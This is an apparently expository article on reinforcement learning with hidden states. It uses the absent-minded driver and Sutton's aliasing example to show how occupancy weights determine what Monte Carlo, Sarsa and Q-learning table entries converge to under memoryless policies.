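# Action values for observations that hide several states: what value-based learners estimate and optimize

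## Hidden states, shared observations and the two kinds of learner

Reinforcement learning is the part of machine learning in which a program learns how to act by trial and error. The program, or learner, repeatedly picks an action and gets a numerical reward, aiming to collect as much reward as it can over time. Value-based learners keep a table of action values. Each entry estimates how much reward will follow if the learner takes a certain action in a certain situation, and the learner favors the actions with the highest entries. The standard theory assumes that the learner can tell situations apart. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore make this assumption in the first six sections of their survey of the field, *Reinforcement Learning*, and drop it in the seventh. Real sensors often can't distinguish every situation. When two different situations produce the same reading, the learner has one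 entry for each action where the theory calls for two.

A road with two junctions is enough to show the problem. A driver reaches junction s1 first and, after continuing, junction s2. At each junction the driver can EXIT or CONTINUE. Exiting at s1 gives a reward of 0, exiting at s2 gives 4, and continuing past both gives 1 at the end of the road. The junctions look identical, so the driver observes X at both, and cannot remember whether one has already gone by. A value-based learner in the driver's position has a single entry for "EXIT at X", but exiting gives 0 at one junction and 4 at the other, so it is unclear what that entry estimates.

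The example is the absent-minded driver from Piccione and Rubinstein's *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (1997). Before leaving a bar, the driver plans the trip home. The first exit leads into a disastrous area, the second leads home, and a motel is at the end of the highway. Piccione and Rubinstein used the example to argue that a good plan can look wrong once the driver is on the road. Aumann, Hart and Perry deny this in *The Absent-Minded Driver*. Only the payoffs matter for the question about the table entry.

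### States, observations and memoryless policies

Most of this work builds on the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and the expected reward for each state and action. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action, so knowing more about the past would not improve a forecast. In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), states change in the same way, but the learner receives only an observation, which each state produces with some fixed probability. The state is then called a hidden state. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of an image containing a door, which could come from many places, each of which may require a different action. The usual name for this is perceptual aliasing.

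The two-junction example has two hidden states, the junctions, which always produce the same observation, X. The Markov property holds for the junctions but not for X, because what follows CONTINUE at X depends on what came before. The driver sometimes sees X again and sometimes reaches the end of the road and collects 1.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and a memoryless policy sets the probability of each action from the current observation alone. The driver has one observation and two actions, so each memoryless policy is described by a single number p between 0 and 1, the probability of CONTINUE at X.

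This is a real restriction, but a single bit of memory or a clock can be enough to lift it. Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling, in *Learning Policies with External Memory*, describe a cart that shuttles between a loading point and an unloading point and cannot see whether it is loaded. If the cart has one bit that it can set and clear, a memoryless rule over the observation and the bit solves the problem. The driver could use a knot in a handkerchief as such a bit. van Zuijlen and Antunes (2025), in *Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs*, let a memoryless policy differ from one time step to the next. Under that definition, the driver continues at the first step, exits at the second, and gets a payoff of 4. Here the policy has no clock. Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994), in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, use the same setting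 and search over policies that may randomize. They point out that a policy that changes with time needs a memory of the time elapsed.

The main reason to accept the restriction to memoryless policies is that the alternative is so hard to compute. The best policy for a POMDP depends on the belief state, which is the probability of each hidden state given everything the learner has seen and done so far. Murphy calls computing the belief state and the policy that goes with it "wildly intractable". Finding the best memoryless policy is NP-hard too, so the difference is one of degree. The restriction still lets a policy use recent history because, as van Zuijlen and Antunes note, a policy that looks at the last few observations is a memoryless policy over a richer observation. So whatever holds for X also holds for a learner that stacks its last four camera frames, as long as two hidden states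 can share the same four frames.

### Returns, values and what the driver can earn

The return from some moment on is the sum of the rewards from then until the end of the episode, with later rewards possibly counting for less:

G = r₀ + γ r₁ + γ² r₂ + …

The number γ, between 0 and 1, is the discount factor. If γ is below 1 and the rewards are bounded, the sum stays finite even if the process never stops. One can read 1 − γ as the chance that the interaction ends at the next step. The driver's trip ends after at most two moves, so γ can be 1, and the return is then the payoff.

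The state-level action value Q(s, a) is the expected return from hidden state s when the learner takes action a there and follows a stated policy afterwards. In the example there are four of these. EXIT at s1 has value 0, EXIT at s2 has value 4, and CONTINUE at s2 has value 1, whatever the policy, because the trip is settled at that point. Only CONTINUE at s1 depends on p, since the driver will face X once more and exit with probability 1 − p:

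Q(s1, CONTINUE) = 4(1 − p) + 1·p = 4 − 3p

This lies between 1 and 4, so CONTINUE is always better than EXIT at s1, while EXIT is always better at s2. A driver who could tell the junctions apart would therefore have no dilemma.

What a policy earns in the real environment is its true return, J(p). The driver exits at s1 with probability 1 − p, exits at s2 with probability p(1 − p), and passes both with probability p². So

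J(p) = 0·(1 − p) + 4·p(1 − p) + 1·p² = 4p − 3p²

The slope of the true return is 4 − 6p, which is zero at p = 2/3, where the return is 4/3. Always exiting earns 0, always continuing earns 1, and tossing a fair coin at each junction earns 1.25. Piccione and Rubinstein give these figures, and the same curve applies to every learner discussed below.

Tossing coins helps the driver, even with fixed preferences and no opponent, because X can come up twice on one trip, which gives J its p² term. If X came up at most once, J would be a straight line in p, which is never higher in the middle than at both ends. Piccione and Rubinstein prove more generally that randomizing at the moment of choice can strictly beat every deterministic plan only if a decision maker can meet the same information twice along one path, a result they credit to a 1957 paper by Isbell. Tossing a single coin in the bar to pick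 a deterministic plan doesn't help, since it only averages the plans' payoffs, 0 and 1.

Randomizing can help in a POMDP when the decision maker remembers nothing, but not when it remembers the whole history. This explains an apparent disagreement in the literature. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) states that there is never a strict reason to randomize in a POMDP, which is correct for a decision maker with full memory. Singh and colleagues consider a decision maker with no memory, in a POMDP with two hidden states and one observation. The right action earns a reward of R and moves the process to the other state, where the other action is right. The wrong action earns −R and leaves the state unchanged. A deterministic memoryless policy receives R at most once and −R at every step after that, while choosing each action with equal probability averages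 0 per step.

Even when randomizing with a coin, the best memoryless driver earns only 4/3, while a driver who can tell the junctions apart earns 4. Singh and colleagues show that this loss has no general limit. Merging just two states can reduce earnings by an arbitrarily large amount, because one can scale up the rewards.

### Three update rules

This does not establish whether or how a learner would find p = 2/3, since the learner does not know the payoffs or the road. It has a table of observation-level action values, with one number Q(x, a) for each observation x and action a, and it adjusts them from experience. Three classic rules differ only in the target they move the entry toward. In each rule, η is a small positive learning rate, r is the reward just received, x′ is the next observation and a′ is the next action.

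- Monte Carlo estimation: Q(x, a) ← Q(x, a) + η [G − Q(x, a)]
- Sarsa: Q(x, a) ← Q(x, a) + η [r + γ Q(x′, a′) − Q(x, a)]
- Q-learning: Q(x, a) ← Q(x, a) + η [r + γ max_b Q(x′, b) − Q(x, a)]

A Monte Carlo learner waits for the episode to end and uses the full return, meaning the rewards received from that visit onward. Sarsa and Q-learning use a one-step backup, which combines one real reward with a stored value that estimates the return after it. Sarsa (named for the sequence state, action, reward, state, action) uses the stored value of the action the learner takes next. Q-learning uses the highest stored value of any action at the next observation, whether or not the learner takes that action.

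The three targets can differ on a single trip. Suppose the table holds 2 for EXIT at X and 1.5 for CONTINUE at X, γ is 1, and the driver continues at both junctions, receiving 0 and then 1. For the choice at the first junction, the Monte Carlo target is the return, 1. The Sarsa target is 0 plus the stored value of continuing again, 1.5. The Q-learning target is 0 plus the higher of the two entries, 2. Both one-step targets come from the row for X, the same row the learner is updating, because the next observation after X is X.

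### On-policy and off-policy learning

The behavior policy generates the data, and the target policy is the one whose value the learner is estimating or improving. In on-policy learning they are the same, and in off-policy learning they may differ. Sarsa is on-policy. Its target contains the action that the behavior policy chose, so its values include the effects of any random exploration by that policy. Monte Carlo estimation in the simple form above is also on-policy. Q-learning is off-policy. Its maximum corresponds to a policy that always takes the action with the highest entry, while the data can come from any source, and Murphy mentions older versions of the policy and logs from an existing system.

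In a fully observed MDP, Q-learning converges to the action values of the best policy whatever the behavior policy, as long as the learner tries every action infinitely often in every state and its learning rates shrink at a suitable pace. This is because each table entry belongs to one state and one action, and whenever the learner takes that action in that state, the reward and next state come from the same distribution, regardless of how the learner got there or why it chose the action. The behavior policy affects only how many samples each entry gets, and therefore how fast it converges. If the driver could tell the junctions apart, Q-learning would converge to 0 for EXIT at s1 and 4 for EXIT at s2, whether the driver exited 99% of the time or 1% of the time while collecting the data.

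The guarantee no longer holds when the two junctions are merged into X. If a driver exits 99% of the time, about 990 of a thousand trips end at s1 with a payoff of 0. About ten reach s2, and nearly all of those end there with a payoff of 4, so the average payoff of EXIT at X is about 0.04. If a driver exits 1% of the time, about ten of a thousand trips end at s1 and about ten end at s2, so the average is about 2. EXIT ends the trip, so all three update rules use the payoff as its target, yet the entry for EXIT at X is about fifty times larger with the second driver's data than with the first's. Given enough trips, both drivers try both actions at both junctions arbitrarily often.

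Singh and colleagues (1994) count the separation of exploration from control among the big advantages of Q-learning, but write that no algorithm for POMDPs can retain it, because the policy followed during learning affects how often each hidden state lies behind an observation (the occupancy weights). This is right for a learner that uses its data without reweighting, but probably too strong for one that can reweight its data to correct for the policy that generated them.

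The same dependence appears when van Zuijlen and Antunes use a planner that knows every probability in the model and samples nothing, so noise and too little data can't explain it. They note that in a fully observed MDP the distribution over states plays no role in improving the policy, so a planner can improve the action at every time step at once. In a POMDP, changing the action at one step alters which hidden states turn up later and therefore the observation-level values there, so the planner has to recompute before it makes the next improvement.

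One response, which Peshkin and colleagues argue for, is to make the learner on-policy. When observations hide states, the value of an action depends on the policy being followed. A learner that evaluates the policy it is running, as Sarsa does, therefore weights the hidden states correctly without having to know the weights. In Markov problems, people often treat Sarsa's sensitivity to its own policy as a nuisance because it complicates exploration.

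Being on-policy does not guarantee that a learner will find the best memoryless policy. Gözel (2026), in *Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability*, studies a control problem in which the learner observes and controls one quantity while a second, hidden quantity affects the first. The best memoryless policy is nearly ideal there, with a cost only 10.4% higher than that of the best controller that uses everything observed so far. The learner is on-policy and uses one-step backups, but its average update is zero only at a policy whose cost is 35% higher than that of the best memoryless one. Six runs that began at the best memoryless policy all drifted away from it. Gözel doesn't prove that such runs ever reach the policy where the average update is zero, and the exact figures apply to one solvable problem. The algebra shows that the cause is wrong value estimates,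 even though the learner's formula for them could have expressed the true values exactly. In the accompanying deep-learning experiments, giving the learner a memory of past observations did not help, but making it look further ahead before relying on its own stored values did.

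## How visits to hidden states set the weights in the average

The two drivers whose value estimates for EXIT at X ended up at about 0.04 and 2 had the same road, payoffs and update rule. They differed only in the share of their exits taken at each junction. The policy and the road determine these shares, which can be computed with a few lines of probability.

### What a table entry settles on

Consider a single entry Q(x, a), and let the learning rate at its nth update be 1/n. Write Tₙ for the target of that update, under any of the three rules. Then

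Qₙ = Qₙ₋₁ + (1/n)(Tₙ − Qₙ₋₁)

Multiplying by n gives n·Qₙ = (n − 1)·Qₙ₋₁ + Tₙ. So n·Qₙ is the sum of all the targets so far, and Qₙ is their ordinary average. The first update has a learning rate of 1, so it replaces the entry's initial value completely.

These targets came from different hidden states. If n(s) of the n updates happened in hidden state s, the same average can be split up:

Qₙ = Σₛ (n(s)/n) × (average target over the updates in s)

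This much is bookkeeping and holds for any list of numbers. Probability comes in when n grows while the policy stays fixed. The share n(s)/n then approaches a long-run share, w(s | x, a). The average target in s approaches its expected value given s and a, because the Markov property still holds for the hidden states. The entry therefore settles on

Q(x, a) = Σₛ w(s | x, a) · E[target | s, a]

A conditional expectation is the average of a quantity over the cases that meet some condition. Here the quantity is the target, and the condition is that the learner observed x and took action a. The learner doesn't have to store or apply the weights, because they are the proportions of its updates that come from each hidden state.

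Suppose a driver with p = 1/2 makes 1,000 trips. All of them reach s1, and about 500 exit there with a payoff of 0. The other 500 or so reach s2, where about 250 exit with a payoff of 4. The total payoff from these 750 exits is about 1,000, so the entry for EXIT at X is about 1,000/750 = 4/3.

Learning rates other than 1/n also work, usually provided that their sum is infinite and the sum of their squares is finite. These conditions let the learner keep correcting the entry while the effect of noise shrinks to zero. With a constant rate, the entry keeps fluctuating around the limit.

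One-step backups are harder to analyze than full returns because their targets include other table entries, which are still changing. Singh and colleagues first analyze a learner that freezes its table for many steps, collects the changes, and then applies them all at once. A long enough batch contains the hidden states in nearly their long-run proportions. They then argue that the difference between this learner and one that updates at every step vanishes as the learning rates shrink.

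Chandak, Shah and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning in Non-Markovian Environments*, split each Q-learning update into three parts: a pull toward the long-run average target, ordinary noise, and an offset that arises because the current visit, given the history before it, differs from the average visit. For EXIT at X with p = 1/2, the offset is −4/3 at s1 and +8/3 at s2. Exits at s1 are twice as common as exits at s2, so the offsets cancel over time. Chandak and colleagues show that this cancellation happens in general, but the guarantees on its speed are weaker than those for ordinary noise. A learner with limited data may therefore be some way from the limit, even with a well-chosen learning rate.

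### Weights from long-run frequencies and from visit counts

It remains to find the weights. In a continuing task, which never ends, let d(s) be the fraction of time steps that the process spends in hidden state s in the long run, under the policy in use. Let P(x | s) be the probability that s produces observation x. By Bayes' rule, the probability of s given x is

w(s | x) = P(x | s) d(s) / Σₛ′ P(x | s′) d(s′)

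Singh and colleagues use these weights to define the value of an observation. The policy affects the weights only through d(s), because P(x | s) is a property of the sensor. To ensure that d(s) exists, they assume that the underlying process is ergodic under every fixed policy, which means roughly that it keeps returning to all its states and that where it started eventually stops affecting how likely it is to be in each one.

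The driver's problem becomes a continuing task if a new trip starts at s1 as soon as the last one ends. Every visit to s2 follows a CONTINUE at s1, so d(s2) = p·d(s1). The two fractions sum to 1, so d(s1) = 1/(1 + p) and d(s2) = p/(1 + p). These are also the weights, because the driver always sees X at both junctions. The sensor would change the weights if the driver noticed a landmark at s2 half the time and saw X otherwise. Then only half of the visits to s2 would count as visits to X, and the weights would be in the ratio 1 to p/2.

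In an episodic task, the natural quantity is the expected number of visits to s in one episode, m(s). Over N episodes there are about N·m(s) visits to s, and N cancels when one takes shares. The formula is therefore the same with m in place of d:

w(s | x) = P(x | s) m(s) / Σₛ′ P(x | s′) m(s′)

To find m(s), add the probability that an episode starts in s to the expected number of arrivals from other states. Each trip starts at s1 and never returns there, so m(s1) = 1. It reaches s2 with probability p, so m(s2) = p. Hence

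w(s1 | X) = 1/(1 + p)  and  w(s2 | X) = p/(1 + p)

| p | Expected visits to s1 and s2 | Weight on s1 | Weight on s2 | Average payoff of EXIT, 4p/(1 + p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 and 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 1 and 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 4/3 |
| 1 | 1 and 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2 (as p approaches 1) |

The weight on s2 never goes above one half, because every visit to s2 comes after a visit to s1. The entry for EXIT therefore never exceeds 2 under a memoryless policy, even though exiting at s2 gives a reward of 4.

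These weights are ratios of totals across trips. The table gets one update per visit, so longer trips count for more. Averaging the share of s2 within each trip would weight all trips equally and give the wrong answer. That share is 0 for a trip that ends at s1 and 1/2 for a trip that reaches s2, so the average is p/2. At p = 1/2 that is 1/4, while the correct weight is 1/3.

*Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs* (Hutter, 2014) derives similar weights in a way that also covers learners whose policy changes as they learn. In a single long run, each time step happens only once, so the learner can't estimate which histories tend to lie behind an observation at step 1,000, but it can pool all the steps. Hutter weights each step by the probability that the observation and action occur at that step, and shows that simple counting then converges to the pooled average. The samples need not be independent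 or come from the same distribution, as long as a law of large numbers holds for them and the observation-action pair continues to occur in a non-vanishing fraction of steps. For the driver, step 1 of a trip is always at s1, and step 2, which happens with probability p, is always at s2, so pooling the steps again weights s1 and s2 in the ratio 1 to p.

### First visits only

Sarsa and Q-learning update the table at every step, so they use every visit. Monte Carlo estimation has a common variant that uses only the first visit to an observation in each episode. First-visit and every-visit Monte Carlo converge to the same values in a fully observed MDP, where people choose between them on statistical grounds, but they converge to different values when observations hide states.

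The driver's first visit to X is always at s1, so the first-visit weights are 1 on s1 and 0 on s2 for every p. In the 1,000 trips above, the first-visit learner would use the 500 exits at s1 and ignore the 250 at s2, so its entry for EXIT would be exactly 0. Its entry for CONTINUE would approach 4 − 3p, the state-level action value at s1.

Pendrith and McGarity give the general formula in *An Analysis of non-Markov Automata Games*. They define the hidden state as the observation and the history that led to it. The first-visit value of an action is then its average value over all histories that can lead to a first visit, where each history's weight is its probability under the policy divided by the probability that a first visit happens.

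They also prove that changing the policy at x leaves the first-visit weights for x unchanged. The learner makes no choice at x before its first visit, so its action probabilities there can't affect how it arrives. This is why p does not appear in the driver's first-visit weights. Every-visit weights can depend on the policy at x, because a choice at the first visit can affect whether there is a second.

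Choices at other observations still affect the weights. Suppose a fork with its own observation, Y, comes before the junctions. One branch joins the road at s1 and the other at s2. If the driver takes the branch to s1 with probability q, the first-visit weights at X are q for s1 and 1 − q for s2. The every-visit weights are in the ratio q to 1 − q + qp, so they depend on the choices at both Y and X.

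### Observations and actions that never come up

If the policy never leads to x, the formula for the weights becomes zero divided by zero, and Pendrith and McGarity leave the value undefined. They explain that the usual remedy, which is to suppose that the process starts at x, works only in a fully observed MDP. When x hides several states, what follows depends on how the learner reached x.

Letting the policy make rare mistakes doesn't determine a single value at X either. Suppose the fork at Y has a third branch that goes straight home, and the driver nearly always takes it. If the driver takes the branch to s1 with probability ε and the branch to s2 with probability 2ε, the first-visit weights at X are 1/3 for s1 and 2/3 for s2, however small ε is. Swapping the two probabilities swaps the weights, so the value at X as mistakes become rarer depends on the relative probabilities of the two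 mistakes.

The table entry still holds its initial value. The same is true for an action that the policy never takes at an observation it does visit. A driver with p = 1 visits both junctions on every trip but never exits, so the 2 in the last row of the table above is a limit that this driver's data would never produce. Convergence theorems exclude such cases by assumption. Chandak and colleagues require every pair of situation and action to have positive long-run probability, and the theorem in *Q-Learning for Stochastic Control Under General Information Structures and Non-Markovian Environments* has both positivity and ergodicity conditions.

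### Why both actions have the same weights

The limit of a table entry has weights w(s | x, a), which could in principle differ between actions, but the weights computed for X have no action in them. This is legitimate if the behavior policy is stationary, meaning that its action probabilities don't change over time, and if it uses only the current observation. By Bayes' rule,

w(s | x, a) = w(s | x) · P(a | s, x) / P(a | x)

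If the policy chooses a with probability π(a | x) whatever the hidden state is, then P(a | s, x) and P(a | x) both equal π(a | x). Their ratio is 1, so w(s | x, a) = w(s | x) for every action the policy sometimes takes.

The driver's visit counts confirm this. Each trip has 1 − p expected exits at s1 and p(1 − p) at s2, a ratio of 1 to p. The expected continuations are p at s1 and p² at s2, which is the same ratio. *Periodic agent-state based Q-learning for POMDPs* (Sinha, Geist and Mahajan, 2024) uses the same cancellation for learners that act on a summary of past observations. The summary replaces x, and the weights don't depend on the action because the policy depends only on the summary.

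If the policy depends on more than x, or changes while the data are being collected, the fraction can differ from 1. The weights are then P(s | x, a), with a separate set for each action, as when the trips were recorded by a driver who could tell the junctions apart. Singh and colleagues state their Q-learning theorem in this more general form.

### When the policy drops out

The weights usually depend on the policy, but in four situations the policy doesn't affect the weights, or its effect on them doesn't change the values.

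The simplest case is full observability, where each observation comes from only one hidden state. That state has weight 1 whatever the policy.

A complete record also works, even when it leaves the learner unsure of the hidden state. Suppose the learner's observation at time t is the whole history h = o₁ a₁ o₂ a₂ … oₜ, containing everything it has seen and done. The joint probability of this history and a particular path through the hidden states s₁, …, sₜ is a product with two kinds of factors:

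- factors from the environment: the probability of starting in s₁, of each move to the next hidden state given the action, and of each observation given the hidden state
- factors from the learner: π(a₁ | h₁), π(a₂ | h₂) and so on, where each hₖ is the part of the record available at that time

The learner's factors depend only on the record, so they are the same for every hidden path that fits it. The probability of sₜ given h is the sum of the products for all paths that end in sₜ, divided by the sum for all paths. The learner's factors appear in every term of both sums, so they cancel.

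Suppose a longer road has three identical junctions, and the trip starts at the first with probability 1/4 and at the second with probability 3/4. A driver who remembers everything continues once and sees X again. The probability of starting at the first junction and continuing is p/4, and the probability of starting at the second and continuing is 3p/4. So the driver is now at the second junction with probability 1/4 and at the third with probability 3/4, for any p above 0. A driver without memory would have to weigh visits to all three junctions, and the result would depend on p.

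Control theorists call this the policy independence of beliefs. Sinha and colleagues cite a 1975 discussion of it by Witsenhausen, and they attribute the behavior policy's effect on Q-learning's limit to the lack of this property. Tavafoghi, Ouyang and Teneketzis (2018), in *A Unified Approach to Dynamic Decision Problems with Asymmetric Information*, give the condition for it as perfect recall. According to the lecture notes *Lecture info patterns*, the distribution of the state, given past observations and controls, does not depend on how the engineer designed the controller. *Information-Theoretic Meta Dynamic Programming for Signalling and Control of POMDPs* (2026) proves that the step-by-step updating of the belief is still independent of the policy when the policy is randomized. The future cost given the belief doesn't depend on past strategy either, according to *Decentralized stochastic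 control* (2013), so a planner can work backward from the end without knowing how it will reach each point.

For the policy's probabilities to cancel, the record must include the learner's own actions. If it contains only observations, two hidden paths with the same observations may involve different actions, and their probabilities under the policy no longer cancel. Other agents' hidden actions cause the same problem. Tavafoghi and colleagues study several decision makers who each see something different. In that setting, one agent's belief depends on the others' strategies because it must also infer their hidden choices.

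Many poker programs use counterfactual values, a close parallel from game theory. When a player can't tell several positions apart, the counterfactual value of an action weights each position by the probability that chance and the opponents lead to it, leaving out the player's own action probabilities. In a game of perfect recall, the player has made the same choices on the way to each of these positions, so the omitted factor is the same for all of them and the rescaled weights equal the ordinary conditional probabilities. The absent-minded driver doesn't have perfect recall. The omitted factor is 1 at s1 and p at s2, and leaving it out would give weights of one half each, which match the occupancy weights only at p = 1.

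A complete record gets longer at every step. Hutter points out that no history ever repeats in a single continuing run, so a table with one row per history would never get a second sample for any row. Practical learners therefore keep only part of the record, which makes the values they learn depend somewhat on the policy. This dependence is small if the missing part hardly matters for predicting what comes next.

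The weights also don't depend on the policy when the learner's actions cannot affect the hidden feature and the feature has the same distribution at every visit, whatever the learner did before. Suppose a driver can tell the junctions apart, and a coin toss each morning decides whether the exit at s2 gives a reward of 3 or 5. The observation "s2" now covers two hidden states, each with weight 1/2 under every policy that reaches s2, so EXIT at s2 is worth 4 on average.

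A learner can change the weights without influencing the hidden feature, because its earlier actions can affect which values of the feature appear in the data. Suppose a radio at s1 announces the result of the toss, and the driver has forgotten it by s2. A driver who exits at s1 on the bad days reaches s2 only on the good ones, so the entry for EXIT at s2 rises to 5. The same can happen with weather, the time of day or another person's mood, whenever an earlier observation gives some information about it.

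When an action has the same value in every hidden state behind an observation, the policy may still change the weights, but this has no effect on the average. Hutter proves a strong version of this for policies that act the same way in all merged histories. If each action's value is also the same across those histories, their transitions and rewards can be averaged with any weights, even ones that no policy would produce, and solving the resulting MDP gives the correct values. A similar theorem holds for the values of the best policy.

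Hutter's example has four states, which the observation merges into two pairs. From one state in the first pair, the process stays within the pair half the time, while from the other it always leaves, so the observation is far from Markov. The rewards offset this difference exactly, and both states have the value γ/(1 − γ²), or about 4.74 when γ is 0.9. Majeed and Hutter, in *On Q-learning Convergence for Non-Markov Decision Processes*, ran Q-learning on this example and found that it converged to the true values. They prove that it does so whenever merged histories share the same optimal action values, under any behavior policy that keeps trying every action at every observation. They call this condition necessary as well as sufficient for convergence, which is right only if convergence means reaching the true optimal values. Without the condition, Q-learning can still converge, but its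 limit can't be correct for all the merged histories, because histories with different optimal values share a single entry.

It is less clear how often the condition holds in practice. Majeed and Hutter chose the rewards in both of their test problems to offset the hidden differences. Hutter shows that grouping histories by their optimal action values always meets the condition approximately, and that the number of groups needed doesn't depend on the size of the environment. With two actions, rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, his upper bound is about nine million groups for a policy within 1 of the best possible value. But the grouping requires the optimal values, which the learner is trying to find. The optimal values within a group must also be close for the guarantee to be useful. If they differ by up to ε, the loss is at most 2ε/(1 − γ)², which is 200ε at γ = 0.9. Since no value can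 exceed 10, this bound is uninformative once ε reaches 0.05.

Averaged action values can rank actions wrongly even when the merged states agree on the best action. In another of Hutter's examples, only the next reward counts. Action α pays 1/6 in the first state and 1 in the second, while β pays 0 and 1/2, so α is better in both. But α always leads to the first state, and β leads to either with equal probability. If each action's rewards are weighted by how often the states occur when the agent always takes that action, α averages 1/6 and β averages 1/4, so β wrongly appears better. If both actions had the same weights, α would have the higher average whatever those weights were.

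Even the best action differs between the driver's junctions. If both exits gave a reward of 4, the entry for EXIT would be 4 for every p. The full-return entry for CONTINUE would still change with p, because the driver can exit after continuing at s1 but not after continuing at s2.

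## Full returns and one-step backups average different things

Both update rules use the same target for EXIT at X, which ends the trip, but different targets for CONTINUE. When a driver continues at s1, a Monte Carlo learner uses the actual payoff for the rest of the trip, while Sarsa uses a value already stored for X. If the driver keeps to one policy and learns only from trips under that policy, both learners have the same occupancy weights but average different quantities, and more data won't make their entries equal.

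### The two equations

For a Monte Carlo learner, the expected target after action a in hidden state s is the state-level action value, by definition. The entry therefore settles on

Q_full(x, a) = Σₛ w(s | x) Q(s, a)

Singh and colleagues define the value of an observation as the matching average of state values, reasoning that a hidden state has the same value whether or not the learner can see it. Jaakkola, Singh and Jordan, in *Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Partially Observable Markov Decision Problems*, show how to estimate such averages in a task that never ends. Their learner starts a new running sum at every visit to an observation, assigns it to the action taken there, and measures rewards relative to the long-run average reward. It also needs a discount factor that gradually approaches 1 as visits accumulate, because the estimates may not converge if the factor is 1 from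 the start.

A one-step learner replaces everything after the first reward with a stored value. Write R(s, a) for the expected reward. The entry settles on the solution of

Q_one(x, a) = Σₛ w(s | x) [R(s, a) + γ Σₓ′ P(x′ | s, a) V_one(x′)]

where V_one(x′) is the average of the entries for x′, weighted by the policy's action probabilities:

V_one(x′) = Σ_b π(b | x′) Q_one(x′, b)

The unknown values appear on both sides of the equation, so the solution is a fixed point, a table that the average update leaves unchanged. Singh and colleagues prove that one-step learning converges to the fixed point of the corresponding equation for observation values. Allen, Kirtland and colleagues (2024) derive the equation for action values in *Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy*.

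To see where the two equations part, expand the state-level action value by one step:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

The full return and the one-step backup have the same reward terms. The full return also contains V(s′), the value of the hidden state that the process reached, while the one-step backup contains V_one(x′), which is the same number for every hidden state that produces x′.

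One-step values are therefore the exact values of a different process, the averaged MDP. Its states are the observations, and its rewards and transitions are the true ones averaged with the occupancy weights. It behaves like the real environment would if, after every move, the hidden state were redrawn from those that could produce the current observation, in proportion to their weights. If each observation comes from only one hidden state, redrawing changes nothing and the two equations have the same solution.

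### Sutton's example

Singh and colleagues illustrate the difference with an example from Richard Sutton that has six states and five observations. State 1 leads to state 2 or state 3 with equal probability. One leads to state 4a and the other to state 4b, and both of those lead to state 5. The step to state 5 gives a reward of 2 on one of the two routes, and every other step gives 0. States 4a and 4b share observation 4, while each of the other states has its own observation. The learner has no choices to make, so only the values of the observations matter.

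Suppose the episode ends at state 5 and γ is 1. Half the visits to observation 4 lead to a payoff of 2 and half lead to nothing, so one-step and Monte Carlo learners both give it a value of 1. From either state 2 or state 3, a one-step learner gets a reward of 0 and looks up the value of observation 4. It therefore stores 1 for both states' observations, even though one always leads to the payoff and the other never does. A Monte Carlo learner stores the correct values, 2 and 0.

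Observations 2 and 3 each identify their state, yet their one-step values are wrong. The two methods agree about the aliased observation that causes these errors. Checking that an observation reveals the state is therefore not enough to trust its one-step value, because that value also depends on the observations that can follow. Learners can also blend the two kinds of target with a trace parameter λ, where 0 gives the one-step backup and 1 gives the full return. In this example, the blended values are 1 + λ and 1 − λ.

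### The driver at p = 2/3

The same calculation for the driver needs both actions. At p = 2/3, the best memoryless policy, the occupancy weights are 1/(1 + p) = 3/5 on s1 and p/(1 + p) = 2/5 on s2. The state-level values of EXIT are 0 and 4. Those of CONTINUE are 4 − 3p = 2 at s1 and 1 at s2. The full-return entries are

- EXIT: 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 1.6
- CONTINUE: 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 1.6

The one-step entry for EXIT is also 1.6, because there is no next observation to look up. Call the one-step entry for CONTINUE c. A driver who continues at s1 gets no reward and sees X again, so the expected target there is the stored value of X under the policy, V = 1/3 × 1.6 + 2/3 × c. At s2 the target is the payoff, 1. Hence

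c = 3/5 × (1.6/3 + 2c/3) + 2/5 × 1 = 0.72 + 0.4c

which gives c = 1.2 and V = 4/3.

| Entry | Expected target at s1 | Expected target at s2 | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| EXIT, either method | 0 | 4 | 1.6 |
| CONTINUE, full return | 2 | 1 | 1.6 |
| CONTINUE, one-step backup | 4/3 | 1 | 1.2 |

The figure of 4/3 is familiar: it is the true return of this policy. The match holds for every p strictly between 0 and 1. The entry for EXIT is 4p/(1 + p) and the one-step entry for CONTINUE is (V + p)/(1 + p), so

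V = (1 − p) × 4p/(1 + p) + p × (V + p)/(1 + p)

Multiplying by 1 + p gives V + pV = 4p(1 − p) + pV + p². The pV terms cancel, leaving V = 4p − 3p² = p(4 − 3p), which is J(p).

The full-return value of X is higher. A driver at s2 expects 4(1 − p) + p = 4 − 3p, and a driver at s1 expects p times that, since exiting at s1 pays nothing. With weights of 1/(1 + p) and p/(1 + p), the average is

[p(4 − 3p) + p(4 − 3p)]/(1 + p) = 2p(4 − 3p)/(1 + p)

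This value is 2/(1 + p) times the true return. At p = 2/3 the value is 1.6, which is 20% more than a driver leaving the bar can expect.

### Counting the visits

The method with the cruder target still gets the return right. If 900 trips are made at p = 2/3, all of them reach s1, where about 300 exit with a payoff of 0. The other 600 reach s2, where about 200 exit with a payoff of 4 and 400 continue to a payoff of 1. The payoffs total about 1,200, or 4/3 per trip, and the table gets about 1,500 updates, one per visit.

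A Monte Carlo learner counts a trip's reward once for each visit to X on that trip. Only trips through s2 earn any reward, and each of those visits X twice, so the returns add up to 2,400. Dividing by 1,500 visits gives 1.6. This is a correct average over visits, but it counts each rewarded trip twice.

A one-step learner counts each payoff once, at the visit where the driver receives it. The 600 continuations at s1 bring no reward and have V as their expected target. All 1,500 targets together must average V, so

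1,200 + 600V = 1,500V

and V = 1,200/900. Subtracting the 600 visits that led to another visit leaves one visit per trip, which turns an average over visits into an average over trips.

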